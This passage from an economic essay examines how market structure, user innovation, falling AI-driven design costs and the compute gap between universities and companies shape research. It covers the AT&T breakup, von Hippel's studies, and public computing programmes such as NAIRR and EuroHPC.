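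Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in AT&T's fields than the comparison predicts (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or 1,065 additional patents a year. Research and development spending in the industry also jumped, so companies were not simply patenting more of what they already did. Research also became broader, as the number of narrow subfields in which somebody filed a patent each year rose by about 9%.

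AT&T and its successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a 24% drop, but the number of their most important inventions did not decline. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar pattern in the oil industry after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport to shut out competitors, and patenting in oil-related technology rose by about 15% once the company lost that control.

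### The decline of corporate science

When the breakup took effect, many people worried that Bell Labs would give up long-term research for product development. Patent counts can't fully settle whether it did, because much basic science never leads to a patent. Other large companies were also moving away from science then. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2020) describes the division of labour that replaced the old laboratories. Universities do more of the research, start-ups turn some of it into technology, and large companies concentrate on development and often buy what they need from the other two.

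The new system lacks the ability of the best corporate laboratories to put physicists, chemists and engineers to work on one practical problem for years, at a scale that few start-ups can afford. University research often needs much more work before a company can use it. Arora and colleagues argue that science has therefore been slower to reach the market, even though universities produce more of it. They base this on a long history of American research, with no comparison group like the one in the Bell study, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

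### Inventors in large companies

Although companies did less science, they employed a growing share of inventors. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) linked patents to the employment records of about 760,000 American inventors. The share working for firms more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees rose from 49% in 2000 to 57% in 2016. Over roughly the same period, an inventor's chance of starting a business in a given year fell by about 44%.

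Akcigit and Goldschlag then paired inventors who had joined a large incumbent with inventors of similar age and record who had joined a firm no more than five years old. Those who joined incumbents earned about 13% more afterwards, but they applied for about 6% fewer patents, and each application received about 11% fewer citations.

Akcigit and Goldschlag's explanation is that an incumbent may hire an inventor to keep an idea off the market. Suppose the incumbent's product earns $100 million, and a new idea would raise that to $110 million but cost $20 million to put into practice. A newcomer who used the idea to replace the incumbent would make $90 million. The incumbent would spend the same $20 million to earn only $10 million more, so it prefers to leave the idea unused. But it would lose $100 million if the newcomer replaced it, so it can pay the inventor more than the newcomer can.

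The figures are consistent with this account but do not prove it, and Akcigit and Goldschlag acknowledge that their estimates are not causal. Patent records cannot show which ideas a company shelved. Inventors at large firms may also spend more time improving existing products, or on work their employers prefer to keep secret.

The very largest companies still produce much of the most important work. In *Patenting with the Stars*, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2023) studied the top 2% of listed American companies by market value in each decade since 1940. These companies account for a large share of all patents and an even larger share of influential ones. This is consistent with inventors at incumbents producing less, because the two groups differ. A 30-year-old firm with 1,500 employees is a large incumbent but probably nowhere near the top 2%, while some of the most valuable companies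 are young. Akcigit and Goldschlag note that firms that are both large and young have the highest-impact patents.

Turnover in this top group varies. About 40% of the leading companies of the 1990s were still in the top 2% a decade later, compared with about 65% of those of the 2000s. Ma and Yang, who link such changes to technology, found that market concentration tends to fall when unusually novel inventions appear, as in the mid-1980s and mid-1990s, and that it grew during the long lull that followed. Novelty may not fully explain the fall in the 1980s, since the breakup of AT&T let new firms into telecommunications at about the same time.

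### Patents compared with unreleased models

The 1956 decree let outsiders use inventions that AT&T had already published. A patent must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so engineers could study the transistor patents before they had a licence. The developer of an internal AI model publishes nothing comparable. Outsiders may not know what the model can do, or even that it exists. A court could order the developer to sell access or release the trained parameters, but it would first have to find out what the developer had. Inventions made with the model would be easier to open to others if the developer had patented them than if it had kept them secret.

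AT&T had no reason to obstruct its licensees outside telecommunications, because the decree kept it out of their markets. AI developers sell to customers in many industries and compete with some of them. They also have no captive subscribers to pay for research if being forced to release a model reduces their income. An outsider with a copy of the model would still need chips to run it. If the developer or its partners controlled the supply of chips, the outsider could end up like the telephone manufacturers of 1956, who had the right to use AT&T's patents but no access to its network.

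A similar order for an AI model would probably also come too late. The 1956 decree came seven years after the government sued, but the licensed patents still had an average of seven and a half years left. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months, so after a delay that long, anyone could probably already download something better than the model the court ordered released.

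## Inventions made by users

Independent inventors sold their patents, and corporate laboratories mostly worked on things their companies could sell. User innovators invent for their own use, as when a surgeon builds a new clamp for her operations or a factory designs its own machinery. The same company can be both user and producer. Boeing, for example, sells aircraft and uses machine tools.

Users start with knowledge that manufacturers lack. Someone who does a job every day knows what goes wrong and which remedies would be worse than the problem, often without having put any of it into words. A manufacturer would need long conversations, visits and failed prototypes to learn the same things. Eric von Hippel, a leading scholar of user innovation at MIT, calls such information "sticky" because it is expensive to transfer. It can be easier for the user to learn some engineering than for the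 engineer to learn the user's work. A user can also benefit from an invention that nobody else needs, while a manufacturer needs many customers with the same need to profit from a product.

### Where users did most of the inventing

In 1976, von Hippel published a study of 111 innovations in scientific instruments such as the electron microscope. He looked for whoever first got each one working and produced useful results with it. In the 94 cases where he could establish this, 77% of the innovators were users, typically scientists who needed a better instrument for their own research.

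In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel compared these results with those from eight other fields that he and his students had studied. The table gives the percentage of innovations from each source. Suppliers are firms that sell components or materials needed to make or use the product.

| Field | Innovations of known origin | Users | Manufacturers | Suppliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
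| Scientific instruments | 94 | 77 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Semiconductor and circuit-board processes | 43 | 67 | 21 | 0 | 12 |
| Pultrusion (a way of forming reinforced plastics) | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment using thermoplastics | 14 | 43 | 14 | 36 | 7 |
| Equipment using industrial gases | 12 | 42 | 17 | 33 | 8 |
| Wire termination equipment | 18 | 11 | 33 | 56 | 0 |
| Engineering plastics | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
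| Plastics additives | 12 | 8 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Tractor shovels | 16 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The users' share of invention varies enormously across the nine fields in the table. The table cannot give their share of invention in general, because several of the samples are tiny and the fields are not a random sample. Von Hippel's explanation for the variation is that innovations come from whoever expects to profit most from them. A firm that improves its own production machinery can keep the improvement secret and produce more cheaply than its competitors. A machinery maker has to show the improvement to customers to sell it, and competitors can then copy it.

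Some users of a product also invent far more than others. Von Hippel and a colleague surveyed users of software for laying out circuit boards and identified the "lead users", those who have a need before most of the market and gain a lot from a solution. Of these, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the other users.

Von Hippel and another colleague studied machines that run chemical tests for medical laboratories and found that users innovated more on the brands that were cheaper to modify. A manufacturer can therefore encourage or discourage its customers' inventions through its product's design.

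### Inventors at home

*Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2010) reports the first national survey of people who invent for their own use in their free time. Interviewers telephoned 1,173 British adults, and 365 said they had created or modified a product in the past three years. The researchers excluded anything people had made for a job or could have bought, as well as changes with nothing new in them, such as installing an upgrade. That left 104 people, who after weighting represented 6.1% of adults (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 7.5%), or about 2.9 million people. One had put a metal hook on a fishing rod to pull down treetops for trimming. Another had rewired a washing machine so that it would only spin.

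The average project took 4.8 days and cost £101. Von Hippel and colleagues valued the time at average pay and multiplied by the number of projects people reported, which gave £3.2 billion a year, compared with the roughly £2.2 billion British firms spent on research and development for consumer products. The comparison is shaky because the household figure could be anywhere from £1.3 billion to £5.8 billion, and Britain seems unusual. Von Hippel's slides for the US National Academies put household spending at 33% of firms' spending in the United States and 13% in Japan. In *Household Innovation, R&D, and New Measures of Intangible Capital*, Sichel and von Hippel (2019) later estimated about half for the United States.

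The number of people involved is more certain. Sichel and von Hippel list surveys from ten countries, in which the share of the population involved ranges from 1.5% in South Korea and China to 9.6% in Russia. The American figure is 5.2%, or 16 million people. In an official American pilot survey in 2019, a similar 5.5% of the people screened described a product that met the criteria for a household innovation (NCSES, *Results from the Individual Innovation Survey*).

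Few of these inventors try to own their inventions. In Britain 2% had any intellectual property protection, and the highest figure in the international list is 8.8%, for the United States. Few of the inventions spread widely, either. Seventeen per cent of the British inventors knew of anyone else who had adopted their invention, which could mean a single neighbour. Bengtsson and Edquist (2022), who compared seven national surveys, also found that only a small share of user innovations spreads. People who invent for themselves gain little when a stranger copies them, so they have little reason to write instructions or look for others with the same problem. Exceptions include the personal 3D printer, which household inventors developed, and an artificial pancreas that people with type 1 diabetes designed and give away, and that hundreds of patients use.

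In the British survey, about 12% of people with an engineering or science education had invented something, against 4.7% of everyone else, and the difference remained significant after controls for age, sex and employment. People without that training presumably have unmet needs too, so many of them may have lacked the skill to invent a solution. If so, a machine that supplies the skill should lead to many more inventors.

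### When one person can afford to invent

Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, worked out the conditions under which an invention is worth making for a single user, for a producer, and for an open group whose members share the work and give away the result. They begin with four costs:

- Design cost (d) covers deciding what the thing should do, dividing the problem into parts, solving them and fitting the solutions together.
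- Communication cost (c) is the cost of passing information about the design between organisations. It includes a producer's market research and advertising.
- Production cost (u) is the cost of making the thing from the finished design.
- Transaction cost (t) covers patents, secrecy, contracts and collecting payment.

An invention of value V is worth making if V > d + c + u + t. To focus on d and c, Baldwin and von Hippel subtract the production cost u and the transaction cost t from V and call the remainder v.

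For a single user the condition is then v > d, with no communication cost because the designer and the customer are the same person or firm. A producer needs pQ > d + c, where p is the price (again net of production and transaction costs) and Q is the number sold. Producers can afford much more expensive designs because many buyers share the cost, but they have to find and persuade those buyers.

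An open group must meet two conditions. Each member's own part of the design must be worth more to that member than it costs, and each member must expect to gain more from sharing it than communicating costs. The expected gain from each other member is the chance that they share in return, times the fraction of the missing design they can supply, times the value of the whole missing design. These gains are added up and compared with the cost of communicating. A group of N people who meet both conditions can take on a design about N times as large as one of them could alone.

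Suppose each interested user values a piece of laboratory software at $5,000, and a producer has to spend $50,000 to reach customers, whatever the product. The cost of designing the software then falls tenfold.

| Project | Interested users | Design cost before and after | Worth it for one user? | Worth it for a producer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script for one laboratory's data | 1 | $2,000, then $200 | Yes, before and after | No, before and after |
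| Control program for a rare instrument | 4 | $12,000, then $1,200 | Only after | No, before and after |
| Scheduling tool | 200 | $40,000, then $4,000 | Only after | Yes, before and after |
| Complete data platform | 5,000 | $2 million, then $200,000 | No, before and after | Yes, before and after |

Before design costs fell, a single user could afford designs costing up to $5,000. The same user can now also afford designs that used to cost between $5,000 and $50,000. No producer would ever make the instrument program, because its four customers can pay at most $20,000 between them, which is less than the cost of reaching them. A producer would still make the scheduling tool, but customers won't pay more than $4,000 for it, because they can build their own for that amount.

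Cheaper design also weakens the reason to join a group. Suppose each of the four users of the rare instrument needs a different quarter of the program and values it at $3,500, while the other three quarters are worth $1,500 to them in total. Before design costs fell, each user could build their own quarter for $3,000 and hope to get the rest from the others. With a 50% chance that each of the others would share, joining was worth $750 on average. Now each user can build the other three quarters alone for $900, so joining saves them only $450 on average. If explaining the code to strangers takes $600 worth of time, sharing is no longer worthwhile, though it was before costs fell.

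Falling design costs should help small users most. An expensive improvement that saved a little on each machine was always easier to justify for a company with a thousand machines than for a workshop with two, which could not recover the expense. Baldwin and von Hippel expected cheap computers to make many such improvements affordable for the workshop, because so much design work is calculation.

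### What AI agents do to design cost

AI agents can now do a good deal of that design work for software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks in one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025, a 39-fold drop. In another benchmark, models build web applications from short descriptions. By October 2026, several recent models scored between 86% and 92% on tests of whether the functions worked. These scores are averages over applications, so the share of applications with no faults could be much lower.

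A tenfold fall in design cost is therefore a modest assumption for writing code, but writing the code is only part of the expense. Malo and colleagues also count the costs of checking the software, switching to it, hosting it and maintaining it, and the expected cost of failures. Suppose checking and maintenance make up half of the $12,000 for the instrument program, and AI cuts only the other half tenfold. The total falls to $6,600, which is still too much for one user.

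Professional programmers have run into much the same limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that autonomous coding agents raised the number of changes developers made to code by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means each is a very poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if the two start with equal weight and in equal quantities, even unlimited AI would raise the output of a fixed staff by only about 26%.

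Users who build for themselves have one advantage over professionals, because they know what a right answer looks like. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted an invalid physical calculation in software that had passed its numerical tests. But some faults, such as security holes, don't show up when the user tries the program. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means describing the software they want in ordinary language and judging it mainly by running it. Some were professionals and others could not code. The paper concludes that vibe coding has spread the ability to make software more widely than the expertise to evaluate it.

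How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A faulty recipe organiser is a nuisance to its maker, while a faulty dose calculator could kill somebody. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports early promise, "although with important caveats", among clinicians with little or no coding experience who developed health apps. For software like this, the expected harm from failure may far outweigh the cost of writing the code, so cheaper code makes less difference to whether it is worth building.

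### How much people use what non-specialists build

Non-specialists are making more software. According to Tilley (2026), the number of new apps in Apple's App Store each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. TechSpot (2026) reports almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026 and attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. But downloads grew by only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026. Demirer and colleagues similarly found more new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use. Some of the new apps may have taken users from old ones, but most probably have very few users.

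Download counts are a good test of a product, but they are a poor test of a user innovation because an invention can be worth making for one user. The script for one laboratory in the example above has a single user, and its author would have no reason to put it in a shop. A drop in customers' purchases is a better guide to that kind of invention. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. That is a large share, but the survey doesn't establish how much money was involved or whether the home-made tools still worked six months later.

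American investment figures show no such shift up to 2025. Software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% of all software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But the statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so a working tool that an accountant builds with an agent in an afternoon will hardly show up in the figures. The survey and the investment figures could both be right if firms are building many small programs and still buying the large ones, as the model would predict.

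All these figures are about software, which made up only 14% of the household innovations in the British survey. An agent can help design a baby carrier, but somebody still has to sew it. Baldwin and von Hippel point out that many factories make other people's designs to order, so users who can pay for a small batch don't have to make the product themselves. For physical inventions, production cost is likely to replace design cost as the main obstacle.

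AI could help or harm open groups. The Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 professional programs including Photoshop and Excel, grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, mostly with AI help, and 876 outsiders proposed changes to it. In their plans, its developers rate the typical program as about half ready for real work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) presents an economic model of how such projects may fare in the long run. Programmers who use a package through an AI assistant no longer visit its website or deal with its developers, who often earn their living from that attention. AI also makes new packages easier to write, which encourages developers to start them. But if the lost income has the larger effect, users will have less free code to build on, and designing their own software will become harder again.

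### Small teams and rented models

In *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, the computer scientist Lemire (2026) expects the same fall in cost to shrink research teams. Traditionally, a professor with a good research plan won a multi-year grant and spent most of it on graduate students. Lemire argues that the professor can now give a good plan to an AI as a prompt and let the AI carry it out. He predicts more solo authors and more important discoveries that people can credit to one person working with AI.

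He offers no data for this forecast. It fits mathematics best, where amateurs with ordinary subscriptions have solved open problems. It fits software less well so far, because human effort still limits what developers release. A lone researcher also lacks colleagues who would talk them out of a bad idea, which helps explain why lone inventors did worse in the patent studies. A model can criticise ideas too, but it may again miss the flaws in an idea it proposed.

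Lemire also predicts that access to the best AIs will become far more important than access to many well-paid students. This gives small teams an advantage only as long as they have that access. Most of them will rent it, and a model's owner can raise the price, change the terms of service or stop selling. The medical test machines are a small precedent, since their makers affected how much users invented by making a machine easier or harder to modify. Baldwin and von Hippel describe a closer precedent in platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, where users create most of the content but the companies own the platform and can make large profits from it. A model's owner has even more influence over a user's work, as Anthropic demonstrated with its short-lived policy of giving some customers worse answers without notice.

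Renting may also make it harder for users to keep their inventions secret. The firms in von Hippel's studies could profit from a better machine because they had built it in-house and could keep it secret. A firm that designs its next machine with a rented model sends the details to another company's computers and has to rely on a contract to keep them private.

Users who lose access to AI can usually keep running the software they built with it, though repairs become harder. They can also switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the leading ones. That would not hurt a laboratory with a rare instrument, but a professor racing others to a famous result could lose.

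## Machine learning research after 2012 and public computing for universities

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers called parameters. Researchers soon found that networks kept improving as they were made larger and trained with more compute, and machine learning became the first field in which AI compute was a main research input. Hinton sold a start-up to Google in 2013 and joined the company with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats the three researchers' move to Google as an early sign of a much larger move from universities to companies.

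### Who builds the largest models

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 models that drew many citations, set a record or had historical importance, and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built about 81%.

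Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reached a similar result in the journal *Science* in 2023, though they measured size by the number of parameters. According to Eastwood's article *Study* for MIT's business school, they found that companies built 96% of the largest models. The average company model was 29 times as large as the average university model. Companies, alone or with universities, also held the best score on standard tests 91% of the time.

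By 2025, universities had almost disappeared even from the wider list of notable models. Stanford HAI counts 95 that year: 87 from companies, one from a university, five from companies and universities together, and two from other organisations. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of them. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, and a model can qualify by beating all earlier ones, so the count favours developers who can afford the biggest training runs. It leaves out much academic research that never produces a record-breaking model.

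Universities kept a much larger share of publishing. In Akcigit and colleagues' US data, companies' share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over about two decades, while their share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. University researchers could still publish in machine learning but had little chance of building a leading model.

### The gap in equipment

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues also collected the hardware details in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped university team. In 2022, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters. Companies built 16 of these on their own, and universities built one.

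Access to a national supercomputer did not close the gap in computing power between universities and companies. An academic team trained ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences, on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It was the largest model of its type from a university-led team, but training it used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

Besides money, a large training run needs engineers who can divide a model among many processors and fix failures as they occur. Universities rarely employ such engineers, since doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small groups. Several leading company laboratories also belonged to cloud providers, which gave them computing free or at reduced prices.

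The share of machine learning papers from purely academic teams fell most in the topics that used the most compute. Across 25 branches of the field between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" in a topic's abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in that share. The fall was 2.76% for language modelling. These are correlations, and companies may have entered the topics with the best commercial prospects, which also happened to need a lot of compute.

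*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) offers stronger evidence that compute mattered. It studies 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and uses the fact that few people had expected deep learning to succeed when it did. After 2012, large technology companies and the world's 50 highest-ranked universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while other, poorer universities fell behind the large companies. An analysis of the topics each group wrote about linked this to computing power.

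Many academics responded by studying models that companies had already trained. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. A released model saves a university the fixed cost of training one. It also gives the company some influence over what academics study, because academics can examine the internals of only those models that developers choose to release.

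### How much of a research budget should go on compute

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much deep learning research depends on machines compared with people. They used published models from 2012 to 2021 for two tasks: naming what a picture shows, and locating the objects in it. Their model of research is:

g = A^(θ−1) × S^γ × C^β

Here g is a new model's progress over existing ones, A is the state of the technology, S is the skill of the research team and C is compute. The exponents γ and β are the numbers they wanted to find. If β is 0.15, 1% more compute goes with 0.15% more progress.

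The measure g is the logarithm of the factor by which accuracy rose plus the logarithm of the factor by which errors fell. For example, a model that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% gives 5% more right answers and 20% fewer wrong ones, so g is about 0.27. Including errors gives weight to removing the last few, which is often the hardest part.

Skill is harder to measure, particularly for young researchers with few publications. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson trained a neural network on 49,251 papers to predict citations and journal rankings from the authors' past records and institutions. The network compressed this information into a single number, which they used as S. It predicted these outcomes four to five times as well as the usual measures, such as earlier citations. However, citations partly reflect fame, so S does too.

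If research groups spend efficiently in a competitive market, compute's share of their spending should equal β/(β+γ). The ranges below come from estimates with and without a time trend.

| Task | Models | β (compute) | γ (skill) | Implied share for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures | 96 | 0.111–0.140 | 0.246–0.350 | 29–31% |
| Locating objects | 40 | 0.246–0.253 | 0.319–0.352 | 41–44% |
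| Both together | 136 | 0.145–0.176 | 0.278–0.298 | 34–37% |

American universities spent about 6% of their science and engineering research money on equipment and software in 2020. Even in physics and chemistry, the share was about 15%. Deep learning therefore required a much larger share of spending on machines than university departments were used to.

Researchers' skill still mattered more than compute. In the combined estimates, doubling a fixed team's compute raises progress by 11–13%, while doubling its skill raises progress by 21–23%. But a company can buy more chips far more easily than it can find twice as much talent. To double progress through compute alone, a team would need between 50 and 120 times as much compute, an increase few universities could attempt.

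The data also fit an elasticity of substitution close to 1, the value at which cheaper chips don't change compute's share of spending. The change of method therefore explains compute's large share of spending better than falling prices do.

The estimates have several weaknesses. They show how a group should spend its money under the model's assumptions, not how any group spent it. Teams with more compute may also have had advantages that the skill measure missed. Both tasks had plenty of labelled pictures to learn from, and more compute may be less useful in fields with little data. Because the estimates rely on published models, they also miss most failed experiments.

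### Who left the universities

Many researchers stop publishing when they move to industry, so publication records alone are a poor way to follow them. Akcigit and colleagues linked authors to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau. This let them track the employers and wages, from 2001 to 2021, of about 42,000 people who had published mainly in AI and related fields.

Companies employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Most of the increase came from people under 40, whose rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, while the rate among older researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

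In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Models built on it improve reliably with more data and compute. The share of young academics who moved each year to firms more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees then rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to all other firms stayed at about 2.6%.

The first corporate laboratories were harder for women and immigrants to enter than independent invention had been. AI companies repeated this pattern for women but not for immigrants. Between the first and second decades of the data, the proportion of their researchers born in China rose from 15% to 19%, and the proportion born in India from 8% to 10%. Women's share grew more slowly in companies, from 19% to 23%, than in universities, where it rose from 16% to 29%. The supply of immigrants may now be shrinking. Stanford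 HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

Pay in companies and universities diverged most among the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, the highest-paid 1% of AI researchers in companies earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. The highest-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021. The gap grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million a year, while the equivalent gap among scientists in all fields grew by only 75%. Average real pay for academics in AI fell by 22%, but this partly reflects the growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the data.

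Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who joined companies with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. After three years, those in companies earned 63% more, published about 65% fewer papers and received more than six times as many patents. The increase in patents was small in absolute terms, because these people had averaged only 0.06 patents a year before moving. On average, they published over one fewer paper a year and gained about a third of a patent. Much of their new work presumably became products or stayed secret. The comparison covers only people who remained in industry for at least four years.

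Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Public research helps companies choose whom to hire, and the people they hire then publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in the rest of computer science.

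The Census data end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the later evidence is thinner. Companies have continued to hire famous academics. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award in July 2026, and that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security), mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

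New graduates may have begun to move toward universities. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's report, notes that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the additional graduates took academic jobs. That would reverse a long trend, but the reason may be that companies want fewer beginners, rather than that universities have become more attractive. Schneier and Sanders describe technology companies as betting that AI will replace many junior engineers.

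### Compute or pay

Akcigit and colleagues know what each researcher earned but not how much computing each could use, so their data cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of computing. The move towards large companies after 2017 fits both explanations, because those companies had the most chips and data and could also offer the highest salaries.

Compute probably raised researchers' pay as well. In Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson's formula, ten times as much compute makes each additional unit of skill 40–50% more productive. At the same salary, a company with a large cluster therefore gets more research from a good researcher than a university does, so it can afford to pay more.

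Researchers give up pay for better working conditions. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that companies can fill jobs that allow publication at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Many academics might likewise accept a lower salary for enough compute, but hardly any would give up $1.5 million a year for it. More public computing should therefore help universities keep ordinary researchers more than it helps them keep stars.

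The most sought-after researchers seem to have left universities more for pay than for computing power, whereas a lack of computing power seems to better explain why universities gave up some topics. After 2012, the richest universities could not match company salaries either, but they had better access to computing power than other universities and kept a larger presence at the main conferences, which supports the second point.

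Since these studies, early access to models has become a third attraction of working at a company. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, written with the economist Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) points out that company researchers use models months ahead of anything available to the public. A university cannot buy access to an internal model, however much money or computing it has. As companies use AI to do more of their own research, this access may become a stronger reason to join them.

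Some young scientists want to leave academia for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed young scientists across many fields in the United States. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Neither AI salaries nor the shortage of chips changed enough in those six months to explain the drop.

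### Public computing

Most governments reacted only after they had fallen far behind companies. In 2021, American agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI, as much as Google's parent company spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019. Canada's national computing service for academics could meet only about 20% of their demand for graphics processors in the years before 2023.

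The main American effort to provide public computing for AI research is the National AI Research Resource. A federal task force proposed it in January 2023 as a shared supply of computing and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later. Researchers and teachers at American universities and non-profit organisations could apply, along with some small companies that had federal grants. The pilot used existing government supercomputers and donations, including pledges worth about $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft.

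By comparison, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for customers as well as research, at more than $100 million a day for July to September 2026. The two companies' pledges would have covered about half a day of that spending, and the full $2.6 billion less than four weeks.

The Genesis Mission, by contrast, mainly serves scientists at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and their partners, which include large AI companies. In November 2025, the president ordered the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The following month, the department announced more than $320 million for the work, about what Anthropic spends in three days. University groups outside these partnerships gain little from it directly.

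Europe has put more into shared machines. Bianchini and colleagues report that the European Union committed about €7 billion ($7.5 billion) to EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, for 2021–2027. That is a little over $1 billion a year, less than 3% of Anthropic's current rate of spending, and it also has to cover fields such as climate science and physics. Researchers in participating countries can apply for time on the machines.

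The €7 billion is a commitment, so a finished machine better shows what researchers have received. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer (one capable of a billion billion calculations a second), opened in Germany in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly equal to an H100, a standard AI chip. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so Europe's most powerful public machine has about 0.14% of it.

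RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is meant to help scientists in all fields use AI by bringing together computing, data and training. The European Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million in grants that research groups compete for, which is about what Anthropic spends in a day. RAISE is part of a wider strategy to give weaker institutions better access to computing. It could help a biologist who needs a few hundred processor-hours, but it is far too small to train a frontier model.

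Schemes of this size cannot restore universities' former place in building the largest models, and few supporters ask for that. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted academics to have enough capacity to test companies' models and build alternatives in the public interest. Besiroglu and colleagues would direct public computing to work that companies have little reason to fund, such as making large models easier to understand and building models for neglected diseases or less common languages. They also want any increase in computing to be accompanied by a focus on reducing risks and sharing the benefits fairly. Few universities employ engineers who can manage large training runs, so if governments pay only for chips, the universities that already have such staff may end up using most of the machines' capacity.

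### What researchers can do with fewer processors

Some academics doubt that they need much more computing power, and point out that important work does not take 10,000 processors. For example, the Toronto group used two graphics cards when Google was training neural networks on clusters of about 16,000 ordinary processors. Five years later, Google's researchers trained the original transformer on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which many university departments could have afforded. Universities missed that discovery because Google had hired the people who made it, not for lack of chips.

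University researchers have also improved the largest models without owning one. In 2022, a group led from Stanford published FlashAttention, a way to run the central step of a transformer while moving far less data in and out of memory. The group could show its value on a few processors, and companies adopted it widely. Ideas like this spread because they save money at any scale.

Building a whole model is a harder test. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These results don't show that the model matches Grok 4 overall, and Grok 4 was no longer among the best models by the time of the comparison. Swiss public institutions used up to 4,096 processors at the national supercomputing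 centre to build Apertus, a model with open code, parameters and training data. Schneier on Security describes it as a trustworthy tool for industry and government that isn't meant to compete with the most advanced models.

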